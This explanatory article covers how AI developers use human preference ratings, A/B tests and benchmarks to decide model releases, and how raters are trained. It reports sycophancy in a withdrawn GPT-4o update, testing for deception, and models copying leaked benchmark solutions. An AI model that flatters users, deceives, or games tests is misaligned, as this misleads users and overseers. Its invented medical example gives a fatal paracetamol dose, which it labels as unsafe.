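# Human preference ratings and automated benchmarks in choosing which language model to release

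## What is a human preference gate, and where does it sit in a model release?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and their developers replace them often. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, issued five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year. Each time, the developer has to decide whether the candidate, the model proposed for release, is good enough to replace the incumbent, the model now in use.

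Part of the evidence comes from offline benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores without live users, such as maths problems with known answers or programming exercises checked by tests. Much of the rest comes from people who read the candidate's answers and judge them. A human preference gate is a rule that the developer releases the candidate only if human raters judge it good enough, usually compared with the incumbent. A candidate can beat the incumbent on every benchmark and still fail at the gate if the raters prefer the incumbent's answers.

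### From the end of training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes the company's release process. OpenAI published it a few days after withdrawing a GPT-4o update for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The process starts with a candidate model, which often combines many small training changes that engineers have tested separately.

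The candidate must first get through offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be to users. Calling them a proxy is fair, since a benchmark contains only the questions someone thought to include.

Expert testers, specialists who are often on the developer's staff, also spend a good deal of time conversing freely with the candidate model and reporting problems. At OpenAI, they are experienced model designers with deep knowledge of the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Staff call these sessions "vibe checks". They are meant to catch what automated tests and live trials might miss, and they rely openly on judgement and taste.

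In its 2025 process, OpenAI ran safety tests that would stop a release if the model failed them, called blocking evaluations. Most of these dealt with direct harm by a malicious user. For models at the frontier of capability, OpenAI also checked whether a release could contribute to severe harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it had people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses (red teaming). It also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

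An alarming safety result can also change how a model is released without preventing its release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in September 2026, and the company released it with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

A preference gate would normally come next. Before the public uses the candidate, paid raters follow written guidelines to compare its answers with the incumbent's. OpenAI's May 2025 list does not include this stage. The company's human evidence came from its own testers and from users.

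In an A/B test, the developer gives some users the candidate model and others the current one, then compares their feedback and behaviour. OpenAI starts an A/B test with a small number of users once it has run its safety checks and believes the candidate may be an improvement. It then looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

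Live experiments and offline tests can disagree. In August 2026 OpenAI prepared an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT. On an automated self-harm test, in which a simulated user steers a long conversation towards trouble, 90.1% of the update's replies were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the existing model, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), reports no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in the company's online experiments. OpenAI released the update and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy. The test was deliberately hard, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use, but a small live trial may include few dangerous conversations.

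After these tests, people decide whether to release the model. In April 2025, OpenAI's benchmark results and A/B test were good but some expert testers were uneasy, and its staff decided to launch. OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, and to stop launches on qualitative signals even when an A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in some cases, for users who want to give feedback before a launch. The promise lets human judgement block a launch, but it is looser than a preference gate because it relies on somebody noticing a fault, whereas a preference gate depends on how raters judge the candidate overall.

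### Who judges, and what they can see

Four groups of people supply these judgements, and the phrase "human feedback" can mean any of them.

| Group | What the developer or site asks of them | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Trained paid raters | Score or compare answers under written guidelines | A prompt, often someone else's, and one or two answers, usually without the models' names |
| Expert testers | Talk freely with the candidate and report problems | Whole conversations of their own making, and usually which model they are testing |
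| Public voters | Put any question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer | Two answers to their own question; the names appear after the vote |
| Live users | Often nothing; sometimes a thumb up or down, or a choice between two answers | The product itself, in the middle of their own work |

Paid raters can apply a standard that few users would think to spell out. Apple (2025) had human graders check whether answers sounded native to the user's locale. For example, a British user who asks a sports question in English should see "football", not "soccer". Graders could also flag unnatural phrases. But paid raters usually judge answers they don't need themselves.

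Live users need the answers they rate, but they explain their ratings least. A thumbs-down may be a response to a wrong fact, an irritating tone or a slow reply. Expert testers explain their ratings at length, but they are few, and they know the product far better than its users will. Public voters are numerous and choose their own questions, so a public leaderboard is a useful outside check, though its voters may want quite different things from a given developer's customers.

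### How judgements become numbers

Suppose someone asks both the candidate model and the incumbent whether a cancelled train entitles them to a refund. The candidate replies with a short yes and tells them where to apply, while the incumbent writes six paragraphs on passenger rights.

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to one prompt and says which is better, and sometimes by how much, such as by marking the candidate's reply "slightly better". On a Likert scale, the rater scores a single reply on an ordered scale, typically of five or seven points with described meanings. If 1 means "no help" and 5 means "fully answers the question", the candidate's reply might get a 4 because it leaves out the deadline for claims. A pairwise comparison produces a winner even when both answers are bad, and only the Likert scores would show that they were.

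The win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons a model wins, and the figure means little until one knows what happened to the ties. Take 100 comparisons in which the candidate wins 46, loses 34 and ties 20:

- with ties left out, its win rate is 46/80, or 57.5%;
- with each tie counted as half a win, it is 56%;
- with ties counted as failures, it is 46%;
- with ties counted as successes, it is 66%.

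Whether this candidate would pass a gate set at 50% depends on the convention for counting ties, and published figures use different conventions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "met or exceeded" human experts 70.9% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, so that figure includes ties as well as wins.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers in place of a human rater. In the train example, the developer would send the judge the question and both replies, ask which is better, and get back the letter of its choice within seconds. While improving its models in languages other than English, Apple used GPT-4o as a judge on 1,000 prompts per language, written by native speakers. After careful work on the judge's instructions, Apple found that the judge's results agreed well with its human evaluations, which let its engineers iterate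 faster.

Developers also use human preferences to train language models. They collect people's choices between answers, often train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers can therefore use the same kind of judgement to train a candidate model and to evaluate it before release.

### Choosing among one's own models, and choosing a supplier's

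A developer that dislikes its candidate model can train it further, but a company that buys its model from a supplier can only adopt the new version, keep the old one for as long as the supplier offers it, or switch to a competitor. The buyer usually doesn't see the supplier's raw ratings, and general ratings might not help much anyway, since the buyer cares about its own tasks.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes customers who had run their own tests. Jane Street, a trading firm, used internal coding benchmarks and evaluations of "trading intuition". Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used an internal benchmark and also found the model's reports clearer and more concise. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, described how the model separated documents from established records and pointed out unsupported assumptions, which reads more like an expert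 tester's notes than a score. OpenAI picked the quotations, so the praise is weak evidence about the model. The quotations are better evidence that buyers evaluate models with private benchmarks, supplemented by some expert reading.

### What developers publish at launch

Apple gives an unusually full account of how people graded its 2025 models for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices. Graders compared answers side by side across thirteen kinds of task, from summarisation to coding. The small model that runs on the device did well against the slightly larger Qwen-2.5-3B in every language. The larger model on Apple's servers did well against Llama-4-Scout, a model of comparable size, but lost to Qwen-3-235B and GPT-4o.

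Apple published its models' losses to GPT-4o and still released them, so beating GPT-4o was not a condition for release. These comparisons were with rival models, not with the models that Apple's new ones would replace. Another comparison is closer to what a gate would need. Graders compared versions of Apple's models from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described above, and the later version won 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Apple offers this figure as support for the training method and does not connect it with a decision to release.

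The closest thing to a published gate result comes from xAI, the developer of Grok, which compared a new model with its predecessor on real prompts before announcing it. From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI sent a growing share of its live traffic to preliminary builds of the new model and ran blind pairwise comparisons throughout. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports a 64.78% preference for the new model. But xAI does not give the number of comparisons, explain how it treated ties or identify who did the judging. It also does not name a win rate that would have stopped the rollout, or claim that the result decided the release.

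xAI reported public votes as well. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare unnamed models, one mode of Grok 4.1 scored 1,483 Elo points, 31 more than the best model from any other company. Elo is a rating scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). For 31 points that comes to about 54%. xAI called the margin "commanding", yet voters would still be expected to prefer that best outside rival in 46 of every 100 decided comparisons. xAI's third kind of evidence, a test of emotional intelligence with 45 role-play scenarios, had no human raters in it at all. The judge was Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from the rival developer Anthropic.

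OpenAI's launch posts of 2026 rely much more on benchmarks. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT new default models in August, it reported that answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with one and 68% less common with the other, on an internal set of financial, medical and legal prompts. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) also prints old and new answers side by side, with the company's explanation of why the new one is stronger, but doesn't report how many people agreed. Users had an indirect part in the testing, since one of the test sets in the OpenAI system card consists of conversations they had flagged for factual errors, which a language model with web access then graded. The September post for GPT-6 Astra has long tables of benchmark scores but no human win rate over GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship.

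In its November 2026 launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. The sentence does not identify the testers or give their number. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a broad set of evaluations covering capabilities, safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend).

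GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol, also launched in November 2026, drew complaints from early testers despite strong scores. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens, the units of text by which developers bill. OpenAI said many of its employees already used Sol as their default model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks declared finished too soon and confusing replies. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

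Astra came first in a blind human test of 3D work by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, with 1,318 Elo points against 1,271 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网's *GPT-6.2“拉”了，一个神鬼二象性的模型* (2026). Under the usual Elo formula, that gap gives Astra an expected win rate of about 57%. The same article reports a developer's complaint that Astra's explanations were long and hard to follow. People who rate a finished 3D scene and people who work with the model for two hours can therefore reach opposite verdicts, and the result of a preference gate would depend heavily on which group did the rating.

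OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded part of the point in his announcement, saying that the company has "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). That is hard to reconcile with a strict preference gate. However, complaints from early testers do not establish a win rate, and raters might still have preferred GPT-6.2 Astra to the model it replaced.

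## Why are human ratings treated as the gold standard?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored well on benchmarks, but early testers disliked working with it. The usual reason for taking such testers seriously is that researchers regard human judgement as the gold standard for written answers, meaning they check all other measurements against it.

The argument for human ratings is that developers build chat models to be useful to people, and someone who reads an answer and knows what they wanted can tell whether it helped. Much of what people ask for, such as advice, a summary or a draft letter, has no single correct text that software could look for, so a person's judgement reflects usefulness more closely than an automatic score does.

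Some answers to an open-ended question are better than others, and professionals can evidently recognise them without an answer key. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 business experts to write 413 questions from cases they had worked on, then grade long answers from six leading models without knowing which model wrote each one. The work took more than 4,000 hours. The experts also wrote their own answers to 33 of the questions. Other experts, who didn't know the source of each answer, ranked the human answer above every model's 74% of the time.

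### Counting shared words

Software can score open-ended text by comparing it with a reference answer written by a person. ROUGE, a 2004 method for scoring summaries, counts the words or phrases that the two texts share. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with two summaries of the Apollo 11 mission. One copies the reference's phrasing but says the astronauts went to Mars and collected "Martian samples". The other is accurate but uses different words, such as "moon rocks" for "lunar samples" and "main goal" for "primary purpose".

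The simplest version, ROUGE-1, looks at single words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and the usual score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reference has 54 words. The false Mars answer has 34, and 30 of them match the reference, so its precision is 0.88, its recall 0.56 and its F1 score 0.68. The only words that don't match are "land", "Mars" and "Martian", which appears twice. The correct paraphrase has 45 words, but only 21 match, so its F1 score is 0.42. Thirteen of those 21 are little words such as "the" and "and".

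Rudd and colleagues recommend comparing each answer with several well-written references. This helps accurate paraphrases score better, but however many references are used, a score based on shared words will barely change when one word is false. Correct answers can also differ greatly in wording. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), which tests a system that looks up passages before answering, compared pairs of correct reference answers to the same questions and found an average ROUGE-1 score of 0.28. The system's answers scored 0.26 against those references. The project therefore used an LLM judge for screening and people for the final evaluation.

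Word overlap is of little use for comparing strong models. On 32 of the business questions, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all scored 0.41 on ROUGE, while the experts rated them 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30 out of 5 on average. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) traces complaints about weak correlation with human judgement back to 2003, and cites a 2019 finding that different versions of ROUGE disagree most about highly rated summaries. This is a problem for release decisions because the candidate and the incumbent are probably both good.

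### Tests with an answer key

Multiple-choice questions and programming tasks avoid the paraphrase problem because software can check the answers. But these benchmarks have other flaws, including saturation, which occurs when the best models' scores become too close to tell the models apart.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models divided by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the scores. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. It was at least 0.7 on 29 benchmarks, which means the gap was smaller than about 0.6 of a standard error.

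The figure of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. With the ordinary standard error, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of the five saturation bands, although the order from most to least saturated changes little. Open-ended benchmarks did no better than closed ones, and private test sets didn't help either, though the sample had only four. Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, but a team still can't use a saturated benchmark to tell whether its candidate is better.

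SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects, had both leaked answers and faulty tests. OpenAI reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce, for some problems, the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task, evidently because these had been in their training data. OpenAI also re-examined 138 problems that one of its earlier models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

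OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. Models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, the date given in Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

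People often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy wrong answer keys along with the questions, as Land and M. (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested the effect of flawed questions by running ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks with and without them. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places in the ranking. Removing contaminated questions, which models may have seen before, changed no ranks, so contamination doesn't always affect the choice of model.

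Benchmarks with answer keys don't measure tone or judgement, even when every answer in the key is correct. Surge AI's *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* questions whether any multiple-choice test could measure the ability to write poetry, and mocks an instruction-following benchmark for checking that the letter n appears at least three times. The criticism is fair, but Surge AI sells human evaluation and so has a commercial interest in making it. The company also says that frontier labs use human evaluations as their gold standard. This is hard to confirm because launch posts such as the one for GPT-6 Astra give no human win rate.

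### Does human judgement define quality?

These arguments conflate three claims: that human judgement defines quality, that it measures quality accurately, and that it is the best available check on automated scores. The failings of benchmarks mostly support the third claim. They don't show that raters are accurate, let alone that an answer is good because raters like it.

For style and satisfaction, human judgement comes close to defining quality. If users find a model's replies cold or long-winded, no other measurement could show they are mistaken. But the judgement has to come from the right people, and a paid rater is only a stand-in for the user.

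Raters' preferences don't determine whether an answer is true. Raters who had never heard of Apollo 11 might well prefer a fluent summary that says it went to Mars over a clumsy one that correctly says it went to the Moon. Security is even harder to judge by reading or trying an answer, because a program with a serious vulnerability can run perfectly while the rater tests it. A rater who sees one reply also can't know how months of similar replies will affect a lonely user, or a student who stops working problems out alone. On these matters, a fact check, a security test or a study that follows users over time should outrank a preference. People will do much of that work too, but their authority then comes from the evidence they gather.

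### How accurately do raters measure it?

Two groups of people can rate the same text and show almost no agreement. SummEval, a 2021 dataset, contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that the experts' average ratings correlated with the crowdworkers' at between 0.006 and 0.072, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation.

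Careless clicking can't explain this, because each crowdworker's ratings correlated with those of the other four at about 0.62. The panel would have passed the usual check on raters, which is whether they agree with each other. But the crowdworkers' scores depended on which article they were reading about and showed no detectable link to which of the 16 systems had written the summary. Using their ratings to choose between those systems would have been close to choosing at random.

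Narayanan doesn't establish which panel was right. It was also easier for the experts to agree with one another, because they saw each other's first-round scores before rating a second time.

Experts working separately can disagree a good deal. In the business study, two experts ranking the same set of answers had a Kendall correlation of 0.34, so they agreed on which of two answers was better about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if they had guessed. A single expert's judgment of one answer is therefore weak evidence, but many judgments together can be strong evidence. Averages over all 413 questions still separated the six models clearly.

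Experts miss faults as well. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed every problem to remove unfair tests. The later audit found faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems that remained. Ordinary raters also tend to overlook factual errors in confidently worded answers.

### People as a check on automated scores

These objections are weaker against the claim that people are the best check on automated scores, because a check can be useful without being perfect. In a study of health chatbots, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), human judges marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and weaknesses in particular languages. Two LLM judges tended to overlook these faults and agreed with each other, which would have looked reassuring without the human ratings. The LLM judges still ranked the models reliably,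 but were poor at rating how good each one was.

The business study supports the same conclusion, though Arnal and colleagues conclude from it that human evaluation is unmatched. Their LLM judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, exaggerated the differences between models. It gave the best one 4.54 out of 5 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72 where they gave 3.04. But it ranked all six in the same order as the experts. If a team only needs to know which model is better, the 4,000 hours of expert time added little, at least for models this far apart, though a candidate will often be closer to the model it would replace.

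Some product teams have given people a narrower role in evaluation. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes testing at Dropbox, where early versions of an AI assistant got high ROUGE scores for answers that didn't cite their sources. The team switched to LLM judges and compared their scores with human labels every few weeks. Engineers also reviewed 5–10% of the standard test answers by hand before each release. Automated tests made the routine decisions to block a change, because a one-word edit to an instruction could break the citations. "Formal gates, not human eyeballs, became the only reliable safety net," the team writes. Human judgement still has authority because people correct the judges, but it no longer decides each case.

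Relying on an LLM judge requires a decent check against human ratings, and researchers often accept a very limited one. *MetaSteer* (2026) supports its LLM judge with 50 outputs scored by one postgraduate student, whose ratings agreed with the judge's at about 0.70. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) used three evaluators and 60 examples, and found a correlation of 0.34. The paper calls this "practically meaningful agreement", but that correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

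### How researchers report human evaluation

The most thorough evidence on everyday practice comes from *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched 9,172 papers from the main language technology conferences between 2023 and 2025 for those in which people had evaluated long, free-form text written by models. Five coders then checked 284 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, for 20 details that another team would want to repeat the evaluation.

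The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Not every detail applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to report 15 or 16. Only five papers reported more than 13.

| Detail | Share of the 284 papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines given to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
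| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Steps to ensure good ratings | 22% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

A power analysis calculates in advance how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. No paper used one, so a study that found two models equally good may simply have been too small to detect a difference. The typical study had three raters and 170 items. The coders were lenient and gave credit for any mention of a detail, however vague.

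The share of papers that use human evaluation is also falling, although the number is rising. At ACL, one of the largest of these conferences, 192 of 289 papers on long-form generation (66%) used it in 2023, compared with 351 of 806 (44%) in 2025.

Researchers have begun to use people to check LLM judges. At EMNLP, another large conference, the share of papers in which people and an LLM judge scored the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues describe this as a growing use, which is true of the whole period but not of the last year. A language model produced the labels behind these percentages and matched human coders only 76% of the time on this question, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

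All of this concerns academic papers, and the release tests inside companies may be better run. A developer that rates new models every few months has good reason to train its raters and keep its guidelines stable. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether company tests are better. For example, xAI reported a win rate for Grok 4.1 without details that most academic papers include, such as the number of comparisons.

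## How are raters trained to score helpfulness and safety?

OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA have each published a detailed account of how they chose and instructed raters. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) covers InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers Meta's chat models of that name. NVIDIA's HelpSteer projects publish human ratings that anyone can use to train models. *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200 raters in the United States, and by 2025 the series had drawn on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

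Most of these people produced training data, although OpenAI and Meta also had people evaluate finished models. Deciding whether to release a model based on human preference ratings requires raters with the same skills.

### Recruitment and screening

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies raters. Applicants flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers by quality, and OpenAI checked how often they agreed with its researchers. Applicants then wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these replies out of 7. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a writing score of 6, but it treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice by judgement.

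The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without using the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI designed the test to find people who notice harmful text, and it may have done that, but it evidently didn't make raters more consistent.

Meta put applicants for its annotation work through four tests:

1. A 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90% on the first part.
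2. Forty-two questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two written replies. Applicants had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers.
3. Thirty-one questions on grading and ranking answers. Meta's own team had answered these first, and applicants had to agree with the team on at least 27.
4. Replies to at least 6 of 18 prompts, which Meta's staff marked by hand.

Tests like these favour people who already think like the developer's staff. That helps when raters have to apply a company's rules, but it may also exclude people who disagree with the staff in the ways ordinary users would.

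The choice of raters also limits what a team can test. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) removed prompts that contained code from *HelpSteer2* because their raters weren't programmers. NVIDIA later recruited specialists for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which required a relevant degree for science questions, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages.

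### Guidelines and worked examples

HelpSteer3 raters scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and then chose between them. NVIDIA gave the raters a description of every point on every scale. For correctness, an answer earns a 5 only if it is accurate and leaves out nothing necessary. An answer that omits a little can still earn a 4, provided it isn't misleading.

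Worked examples help raters apply such descriptions. In one from the HelpSteer3 guidelines, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. The first answer correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. The second gives the right date and city but names England. Raters should prefer the first, even though it has two errors and the second has only one, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

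HelpSteer2's guidelines score replies differently even when they give the same answer. When a user asks for a yes or no on whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, the reply "No" earns 4 for helpfulness, the top of the project's 0-to-4 scale. A full sentence saying the same thing earns 3.

Some rules decide what raters would otherwise judge by taste. NVIDIA told HelpSteer3 raters to mark the shorter of two seemingly tied answers slightly better. It also told raters of code to check for sufficient comments, and 38% of their written explanations mentioned length or detail, compared with 31% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues think the instruction about comments probably caused the difference. If so, a model's win rate with trained raters partly reflects how well its answers fit the guidelines.

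### Practice, feedback and live checks

New raters usually practise before their scores count. For the first HelpSteer project, NVIDIA gave raters a training course and preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join. Practice is most useful on items the team has already answered, like Meta's 31 questions, because a trainer can then show raters which rule they missed.

Raters continue to receive feedback after they start work. OpenAI's researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. Meta's reviewers corrected small faults in the answers that annotators wrote for model training, and rejected those with larger faults, adding comments on how to improve them.

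A rater who passes a test may still become careless weeks later, so a team can mix items with known answers into the ordinary queue without marking them. If the rater starts getting these items wrong, someone can review the rest of that day's work.

NVIDIA relied heavily on comparing raters with one another. At least three people rated every answer in HelpSteer2, and two more joined if the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness. At least two reviewers then looked at each annotation, and the quality checks removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Those checks risk removing the work of raters who spot errors that everyone else misses.

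HelpSteer3 raters could use a search engine to check facts but were not allowed to use language models. If a rater copies a chatbot's verdict, the rating is no longer a human judgment, and it costs much more than using an LLM judge directly.

Guidelines also change during a project. OpenAI rewrote instructions that were confusing or inconsistent, and changed some as its researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. The largest change was that labellers put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Those who worked on both had to switch from the priorities they were used to.

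When the rating rules change, raters need new practice items. The incumbent model's earlier scores also can't be compared fairly with the candidate's, because raters gave them under the old rules. It is safest to have the same raters judge both models again.

### Pay and working conditions

Thorough rating is slow. For each HelpSteer3 task, a rater read a conversation and two answers that averaged about 1,700 characters each. The rater then filled in ten scores, ticked boxes for particular faults, and wrote 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness score and 10 to 50 justifying the preference, for a total of up to 550 words. If a supplier pays by the task or sets a tight time limit, raters have a reason to skim and are more likely to miss a mistake buried in a fluent answer.

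The published evidence on working conditions comes mostly from the companies that buy or organise the work. OpenAI surveyed its labellers, and 19 replied. They generally enjoyed the task and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive. The survey was anonymous, which let labellers speak freely, but it was also voluntary, so unhappy labellers could have chosen not to reply.

The HelpSteer3 paper by Wang and colleagues reports how its two suppliers say they treat raters. Scale AI says it sets pay by project, expertise and local living costs, and runs an anonymous hotline for complaints. Translated, which managed the raters for languages other than English, says it pays at least the local minimum wage, limits sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for jobs, and lets them appeal against bad reviews. The paper gives no hourly rates, so readers can't tell how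 generous either company's pay is.

### One medical question on two scales

Suppose a user writes that their back still hurts even though they have been taking ibuprofen, and asks whether they can take paracetamol as well. The candidate says yes, explains clearly how the two drugs differ, and recommends two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every two hours. The incumbent replies that it can't give medical advice and suggests asking a pharmacist.

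The two scales below are illustrations. They follow the structure of the scales Meta used for Llama 2, but the wording is invented.

| Score | Illustrative helpfulness comparison |
|---|---|
| +3 | Candidate much better: it does what the user asked and the incumbent doesn't |
| +2 | Candidate better: a clear difference in accuracy, completeness or clarity |
| +1 | Candidate slightly better: a small difference, perhaps in tone or layout |
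| 0 | About the same |
| −1 | Incumbent slightly better |
| −2 | Incumbent better |
| −3 | Incumbent much better |

| Score | Illustrative safety rating for a single answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Safe, and handles any risk well |
| 4 | Safe, with a minor fault such as an overlong warning |
| 3 | Safe but of little use, such as a needless refusal |
| 2 | Mild or moderate violation: could cause some harm |
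| 1 | Severe violation: could cause serious harm |

Raters would see the answers as A and B, in random order, and software would convert their choices into scores for the candidate.

Only the candidate answers the question, so a rater thinking about helpfulness alone might give it +2 or +3. It gets a 1 for safety because two tablets every two hours adds up to 12 grams a day, which is three times the usual adult limit and can cause fatal liver damage. The incumbent's refusal gets a 3 for safety.

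A separate safety score keeps a dangerous dose visible and lets the team set a limit on unsafe answers that good writing can't offset. Helpfulness ratings alone could miss the overdose because many raters wouldn't know the maximum dose. Raters who did know it would mark the candidate down for helpfulness too, but that would be one loss among thousands of comparisons, and a few better-written emails would cancel it out.

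An answer can be both helpful and safe. A third answer could say that most adults can take both drugs, give the correct daily limit, warn that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and mention who should check with a doctor first. It would score higher than the other two on helpfulness and earn a 5 for safety.

Published protocols treat medical questions differently. OpenAI told its labellers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually outweigh helpfulness. They could favour a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice, where a refusal would beat such an answer. In its helpfulness evaluation, Meta asked raters which answer was better, "helpful while also being safe and honest", and left them to weigh those qualities themselves. NVIDIA told HelpSteer3 raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial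 or insurance advice, so a team that copied those guidelines for a release decision would have no ratings of how its candidate handles medical questions.

HelpSteer2 had a separate pass-or-fail rating for safety. Its guidelines include two example answers to a request for ways to prevent and treat eczema. The first, a long list of sensible measures, gets 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and passes on safety. The second blames the disease on poor hygiene and a tainted soul. It fails on safety and gets 0 for correctness, but 1 for helpfulness.

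### From safety scores to a violation rate

The violation rate is the share of answers that raters judge to break the safety guidelines. For Llama 2, Meta counted a score of 1 or 2 as a violation. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it was a violation.

Majority voting discards some information. For example, it counts an answer scored 2, 2 and 4 as a violation but not one scored 1, 3 and 4, even though the averages are the same and one rater thought the second answer was severely unsafe. A cautious team could send any answer that receives a 1 to a specialist.

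Meta used 1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations, all meant to provoke unsafe answers. The violation rate therefore measures how often a model answers unsafely when provoked, which will be far more often than in normal use. Longer conversations led to more violations than single messages, so a test with only single messages would probably make most models look safer than they are.

The violation rate also depends on the developer's rules. Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations for unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". Another company might not count the same answers as violations. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their content standards probably favour their own models.

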